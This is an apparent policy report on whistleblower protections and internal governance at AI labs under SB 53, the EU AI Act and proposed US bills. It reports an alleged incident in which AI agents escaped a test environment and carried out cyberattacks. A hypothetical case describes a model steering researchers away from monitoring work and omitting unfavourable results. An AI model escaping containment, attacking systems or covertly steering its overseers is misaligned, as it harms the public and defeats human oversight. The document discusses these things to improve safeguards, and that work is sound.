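A covered employee can report an omitted danger directly, but it is unclear what the government would do next. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ruth could be fully protected and still see no result, much like the NHS staff who felt safe to speak up but doubted that anyone would act.

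### Enforcement and the Hugging Face attack

As far as is publicly known, nobody had paid a penalty under SB 53 or brought a retaliation case under its new provisions by early December 2026. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 2027.

At least one watchdog group, the Midas Project, has publicly accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

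The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a larger weakness in SB 53. The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, but SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition includes autonomous cyberattacks among three kinds of conduct, but the harm must also reach the required scale. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

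The state has used other powers. It served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued the company under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

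*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. SB 53 would have protected a covered employee who reasonably believed that the testing could lead to a billion-dollar cyberattack, even though the actual attack was smaller. It would have given less help to someone who thought the monitoring was poor but could not estimate the damage.

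### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for at least one senior executive to support and monitor risk management without also running research or product development. AI labs often combine these roles. The arrangement resembles NASA's separation of its technical authorities from its projects, although the executive still works for the company.

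Measure 8.3 of the chapter asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". It lists several signs of one:

- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Those who assess risk have enough independence to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns and know how to.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
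- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The last item is broader than SB 53, because it protects "any person" and does not require a minimum number of casualties. But the Code offers all of these as examples of indicators, not as separate duties, so a company could lack one and still argue that its culture was healthy. Heavy use of the reporting channels is also an ambiguous sign, as Edmondson found in hospitals, and the suggested survey would help to interpret it. The survey would be useful evidence at OpenAI after the October dismissals.

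The experts who led the drafting also wanted the European AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, to set up its own whistleblower channel. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Office launched one at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says they can report anonymously in any EU language, then use a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions without revealing who they are. The page gives no figures on use.

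For the tool's first eight months, people who used it had no automatic legal protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover such breaches on 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. The Future of Life Institute warned that some member states might apply it late.

The Directive's protection for reports of breaches may be wider in practice than SB 53's protection for reports of danger, because the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks does not depend on what a company put in its framework. If Ruth's lab refused to examine a serious danger, the refusal might itself be a breach. The Directive may not help her much in San Francisco, though, because she would have to enforce a right that depends on European national laws against an employer in California.

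### The federal bill and New York

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the country's security or to people's health or safety. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but also requires a catastrophic risk, which the federal bill does not. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe.

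The bill would also protect reports made inside the company and stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, so these protections were not yet law.

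New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates the largest AI developers, but the state's general whistleblower law is more useful to an employee with a warning. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Ruth would therefore have a better claim in New York than in California, even though California's law is specific to AI.

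### Whether legal duties make companies promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but sets few standards for how strict the framework must be. The law could therefore lead labs to weaken their commitments, because a lab's lawyers would have good reason to delete any promise the lab might fail to keep, or to replace a fixed deadline with a phrase such as "significant effort". Employees would then have fewer breaches to report.

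In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The timing is consistent with the objection, but Holden Karnofsky had been arguing for rewriting the policy for about a year, so he began before the law passed. Anthropic also gave other reasons for the change.

Defenders of such laws can reply that an enforceable promise is better than a broader one the company can ignore. SB 53 also limits how much a framework can leave out by requiring it to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Ruth's lab would have to write something about the kind of danger she found, although an honest description of a weak approach might satisfy the law.

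The European Code goes further by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework. A company that signs it cannot comply just by keeping modest promises, because regulators can compare its methods with the best available. The company and regulators can still disagree about that comparison, but the company no longer sets the standard alone.

More directly, the government could write the standards itself. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to do this, arguing that AI companies could not be trusted to set the rules that protect the public. Senate negotiators were then considering a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A general duty of care could cover a danger that no framework names. But the draft would also override state AI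 laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Depending on its final wording, the bill could therefore take away California employees' right to report a catastrophic risk.

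## How a framework can hear a risk it does not name

As Ruth's case showed, a lab can follow its own framework and California law without anyone deciding whether a warning is correct. Labs could change their procedures in several ways to address this, and a second invented case shows what each change would do.

Nadia works at a large Californian lab whose researchers use an unreleased model as an assistant, and many of them ask it which experiment to run next. She has saved twelve transcripts in which the model compared two research plans. Each time it recommended the plan that involved less monitoring of AI systems, and in several cases it left out a result that favoured the other plan. If the pattern is real, the model may be steering the lab away from research that would expose its own faults. But Nadia saved only the transcripts she happened to notice, and the model may have recommended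 those plans because they were cheaper. The lab plans to release the model to customers in three weeks.

### Five routes for one warning

Suppose Nadia's lab has copied procedures from both Anthropic and OpenAI and is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full.

Nadia starts with her manager, who has no duty to answer and no deadline. He reads three transcripts, agrees that they look odd and asks her to come back when she has more. That is a reasonable response to twelve hand-picked examples, but it can easily end the matter, because Nadia has other work and nobody has written anything down.

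She could comment on the next draft *risk report*. In theory this suits her, because she would not have to show that anyone broke a rule. Her comment would go to the executives and the board, but none of them would have to reply. The next draft is also two months away, and by then the model will have been on sale for more than a month.

If Nadia files a *noncompliance report*, someone must investigate promptly, although the policy sets no deadline. The investigator correctly finds that the lab has kept every promise in its framework, and closes the case. But her concern will appear in the board's quarterly update as an unsubstantiated report, and a director may well assume that someone examined the model and found nothing wrong.

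The *safety advisory group* reviews the test results before the release. Nadia has no right to present evidence to it, but the test team can attach observations that affect how to interpret the results. The team may leave out her evidence, since none of its tests measures the quality of the model's research advice. If the group does see the transcripts, its duty is to advise management, not Nadia, and management can overrule it.

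The *statutory channel* is the only route with a fixed date for a reply, because SB 53 entitles her to monthly updates. But the company could send the first update after the release and say only that it is still investigating. Like Ruth, she would struggle to show the reasonable cause she needs for the law's protection, and the Attorney General might not act on a report because the lab has broken no law.

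Everyone on these routes could do their job properly, and the lab would still not know whether its assistant was steering its research.

### What the published ratings measure

Outsiders might look to published ratings to see which labs are better prepared for a warning like Nadia's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

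The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages letter grades from seven outside experts, who read evidence about nine companies and grade the areas they know. Its governance and accountability area includes three whistleblowing indicators: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

| Company | Speak-up provisions, according to Stelling and colleagues | Process for finding unknown risks, according to Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade from the Future of Life Institute |
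|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 10% or less | B |
| G42 | 90% | 10% or less | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% or less | Not graded |
| xAI | 75% | 10% or less | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% or less | C |

The second column would mislead Nadia, because Anthropic earned its 90 percent largely for letting staff report noncompliance anonymously and protecting them when they do, and her report is not about noncompliance. The third column is closer to her problem, and none of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent in it. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so their scores do not reflect the current Risk Reports, in which the drafters can include a new hazard. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, so G42's high score calls for some caution.

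xAI's two results show how much a score depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues scored only what a framework promises, and they warn that a company may not keep its promises. The institute's panel could also consider a company's structure and record. But the panel's grade covers all of governance, so an outsider cannot tell how much of xAI's F was due to whistleblowing.

In the institute's detailed scores, four of the nine companies got full marks for protecting staff who report inadequate risk assessment or monitoring, and the other five got zero. Nadia could make such a report without claiming that anyone broke a rule, though the protection would not oblige the company to investigate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies then under review zero for monitoring whether anyone retaliated in the year after an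 investigation ended.

Outsiders also can't learn much about how a company behaves from a good policy. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir about Meta. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but this is as ambiguous as a low count of reported errors in a hospital. It would like companies to survey their staff anonymously, and at least 70 percent of staff to feel able to raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

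Ratings may still put some pressure on companies. Max Tegmark of the institute told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and gave Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, but one would expect a rating to produce this kind of improvement, since publishing a policy takes little effort.

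### Eight possible repairs

The evidence for the possible repairs is uneven, and most of it comes from outside AI.

| Repair | Closest precedent | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for gaps in the rules | England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians | Many people use the guardians, but nobody has measured the effect on safety |
| A lower standard of evidence for opening an inquiry than for stopping a launch | NASA's normal practice of demanding proof of safety, which managers reversed for Columbia | Columbia shows the harm when it is missing; no lab has published a test of it |
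| A small budget to test a hunch | None close | Conjecture |
| A written answer by a deadline | California's refinery rules | In use, but with no results yet |
| Review by someone outside the launch decision | NASA's technical authorities | The best of the eight: the Starliner decision, and studies of auditors in other industries |
| Dissent recorded and sent to the board | Anthropic's rule on staff feedback | Testimony after Challenger suggests that it could matter |
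| Pre-approved contact with outside evaluators | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, in part | Too new to judge |
| Regular revision of the risk list | Yearly reviews under SB 53 and the European Code | In use, but mostly conjecture as a way to catch new risks |

### Getting a hunch examined

A *channel for gaps* would accept reports that the lab's rules miss something. Nadia could send in her transcripts without alleging a breach or estimating how many people might die. The channel can be simple. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, suggests encouraging researchers to report worrying model behaviour on the company's ordinary messaging system. METR says it wrote the template to fit European and Californian rules, and does not present it as what it would otherwise recommend.

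The obvious danger is a flood of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab with 3,000 employees receives 300 reports a year. Someone spends half a day on each, and one report in five then needs ten days of work. That makes

300 × 0.5 + 60 × 10 = 750 working days,

which would occupy three or four people full time. A large lab can afford that. It may be harder to keep the channel on its subject, since most of the cases that reach the NHS guardians are not about patient care. If the readers spend most of their week on quarrels between colleagues, they may give Nadia's transcripts ten minutes.

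The readers also need two standards of evidence. To open an inquiry, they might ask only whether a competent specialist would want to know more. To hold up a launch, they could require a result that someone else has reproduced. Nadia's evidence meets the lower standard but not the higher one. With a single standard, the lab would have to choose between ignoring her and letting any employee with a dozen odd transcripts stop a release.

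*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar idea for a single national project that the US government might run to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Technical teams would have to report a dangerous ability well before it reached the level that would trigger a pause. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, but might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. The project's board would make the final decision if nobody had resolved the matter sooner.

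Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Toyota's factories work on the same principle, since any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. A short halt does little harm if the worker is wrong. The proposal acknowledges the risk that someone could use the power to sabotage the project, and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. It draws on interviews with experts, not on a trial. An emergency halt would not suit Nadia, who has three weeks and no reason to think that disaster is near.

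Another part of the proposal would have helped her much earlier. Before staff used a new model to speed up their research, the technical team would have to convince a supermajority of the board that this was safe. Someone might then have tested the model's advice before researchers came to rely on it. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to make a watertight safety argument for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A commercial lab with competitors would find pauses much harder to accept than a government project with none.

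A lower standard for inquiries would also make it easier to postpone the question until after the release. To prevent this, the lab could require the inquiry to finish before the release. Alternatively, it could require a named executive to sign a statement that the release is going ahead without the inquiry's results, which would probably lead the executive to at least ask what the inquiry is about.

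Nadia could make faster progress with a small budget, such as a week of her time and some computing power. She could ask experienced colleagues to write 200 pairs of research plans that they consider equally promising and expensive, with one plan in each pair involving less monitoring of AI systems. She would then vary the order of the plans and ask the model to choose. If the model has no preference and its choices are independent, it will pick the plan with less monitoring about 100 times. There is about a 0.3 percent chance that it would pick that plan 120 times or more, so such a result would justify a proper inquiry.

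A small test can also give false reassurance. A model that chose less monitoring 55 percent of the time would reach 120 in only about one test in eleven. Even that slight lean might matter at a lab where hundreds of researchers ask for advice every day. The model might also behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. Nadia's manager should therefore treat a clean result only as evidence against a strong effect.

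The budget is the most speculative of the eight repairs, because it has no close precedent among the procedures of NASA, the nuclear regulator or the AI companies. METR's template would give money and computing power to staff assigned to manage risk, but Nadia is not one of them. Some researchers would no doubt use the budget for pet projects, but a lab would lose only a few weeks of work a year. In many cases, both sides could examine a result instead of arguing about whether a hunch deserves attention.

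### Getting an independent answer

A *written answer* would tell Nadia what the lab did with her report. California gives its refineries 30 days, but Nadia would need an answer sooner because the lab releases the model in three weeks. The answer should also give reasons. For example, a reviewer might explain that they read all twelve transcripts, found that the model had recommended the cheaper plan in eleven, and would reopen the case if the pattern persisted when the plans cost the same. Nadia could then check the reasoning or collect the missing evidence.

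Such an answer takes hours to write, and a lab's lawyers may fear that someone will use it against the company in court, so they may supply a standard paragraph that thanks the employee and commits the lab to nothing. A tight deadline can also encourage a reviewer to reject Nadia's concern, because dismissing it takes less work than investigating it. The lab should therefore let reviewers answer "we do not know yet" by the deadline, as long as they also say who will find out and whether the release will wait.

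The quality of the answer depends on who writes it. In *review from outside the launch decision*, the reviewer gains nothing if the model ships on time. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent team for this review. Many companies already have an internal audit function, which checks whether their risk management works. It is part of the company but reports to the board, outside senior managers' control.

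Schuett describes three benefits. Auditors could examine how the company decides which tests to run and find weaknesses in its risk management, including dangers that nobody tests for. They could give directors information that had not passed through the executives first. They could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers and keep sensitive material inside the company. He acknowledges that this last role is unusual for auditors, but it would help Nadia. She could show them the transcripts without going through her manager, and they could ask why no test covers the model's advice to researchers.

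Schuett identifies three main weaknesses in the proposal. Auditors slow other people down and may delay a release by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence a formally independent team. And few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. An auditor without technical knowledge might review Nadia's case and confirm only that the lab had followed its procedure for choosing tests.

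Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked through the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditing a model itself gives the most direct information about danger, but it is expensive, interferes with releases and goes out of date quickly. Auditing governance, such as who can escalate a concern and who can override a safety decision, costs less and stays valid for longer. A governance auditor could trace Nadia's five routes on paper and find that none leads to a decision, but only an audit of the model would show whether she is right about it.

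Timing is a problem for both. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss most releases. They also describe rapid reviews outside the regular schedule, which would fit Nadia's three weeks much better. An internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists for such a review to make up for some of the missing expertise.

The evidence for internal audit is better than for most of the other repairs, but it comes from other kinds of work. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Fraud auditors have a good idea of what a false invoice looks like, but nobody has a standard example of a model that nudges its users. Judging by their frameworks, few AI companies have tried internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI,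 zero for it, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent.

Hastings-Woodhouse combines audit with a dissent procedure modelled on the nuclear regulator's panels. Its panel, perhaps drawn from the audit team, would try to resolve the dispute as well as record it. The dissenter could stay anonymous by appointing a surrogate to argue the case. Nadia's colleagues could probably still guess who had collected the transcripts, but she would not have to argue in person against the managers who decide her promotion.

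Under the proposal, the person who carries out requests to pause training would have no contact with the model, in case it had become able to manipulate people. This precaution is especially relevant to Nadia's case because staff at her lab probably ask the assistant to summarise long documents, and a busy reviewer might well give it her twelve transcripts. The model would then be shaping the lab's view of a complaint about its own influence, so her reviewers should read the originals themselves.

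If the reviewer and the launch team still disagree, the lab can record the dissent and send it to the board. The quarterly reports to directors under SB 53 could come too late for Nadia, so a disagreement still open a week before a release should go to the directors immediately.

Objections take almost no effort to record, but they take up the directors' attention. Boards meet a few times a year and receive very long packs of documents. If every objection goes to them, they will skim, and if executives choose which ones to send, they may leave out the most awkward. A compromise would be to send only unresolved disputes, with one page from each side in its own words. This could still become a ritual, because a board can note Nadia's page in its minutes without discussing it.

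The Future of Life Institute goes further and urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would turn the group's advice into a veto. But OpenAI's management also appoints the group, and management might choose more compliant members once they could block a launch. The veto would be more effective if the board appointed the members. Even then, it would help Nadia only if the group had to hear her evidence.

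### Outside evaluators and the list of risks

*Pre-approved contact with outside evaluators* would let Nadia consult an expert outside her lab without asking permission for each conversation. The lab would give staff a list of evaluators and the kinds of material they may discuss with them. An evaluator who had seen similar behaviour in another company's model could tell her in an hour that the pattern was familiar, or that it was probably caused by how she had phrased her questions.

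METR's template contains a more limited version. Independent experts would study the company at least quarterly, and employees could comment anonymously on the experts' report and raise further safety concerns. The company would then share the report privately with its board and government bodies. METR evaluates AI companies itself, so it stands to benefit from wider access, but it also knows from experience what evaluators miss.

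The main risk is a leak, since Nadia's transcripts may describe experiments that a competitor would want to see. Gomez and colleagues list ways to limit auditors' exposure to sensitive information, such as tiers of access and clean rooms, where a reviewer can examine records under controlled conditions. The same methods would work for evaluators. They take time and money, and a lab could make them so cumbersome that nobody used them. The list of permitted subjects, like the list of risks, could also have gaps, so Nadia would need a quick way to get approval for material it does not mention.

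The last repair is to *revise the risk list regularly*. Under METR's template, a lab would reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner after a near miss or a material change in what its models can do or tend to do. The template also mentions models sabotaging AI research as a danger of internal use, so a lab that adopted it would have a category close to Nadia's concern. A strong result from her test should be enough to start a revision before anyone is harmed.

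A committee can meet every year without reviewing risks seriously if it only confirms last year's list. Of the twelve companies, Meta scored highest, at 75 percent, for feeding newly discovered risks back into its assessments. But Stelling and colleagues noted that its process starts only when a model could enable someone to carry out a complete threat scenario. Nadia's worry would not qualify, because she has found an influence on decisions but cannot yet describe the disaster it might lead to. In a better review, the committee would start by checking whether several of the year's rejected and unresolved reports pointed to the same problem.

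Adding a risk to the list also has a drawback, because each one needs a test, an owner and a share of everyone's attention, as we would expect from Heimer's study of HIV clinics. A lab that never removes any will eventually test all of them badly, but if it can remove them quietly, it may drop the inconvenient ones. It should therefore publish its reasons for adding and removing risks. If Nadia's test had shown a strong preference, the lab could have added the model's influence on research choices to its list, with her 200 pairs of plans as the first test and a named person to run it on the next model.
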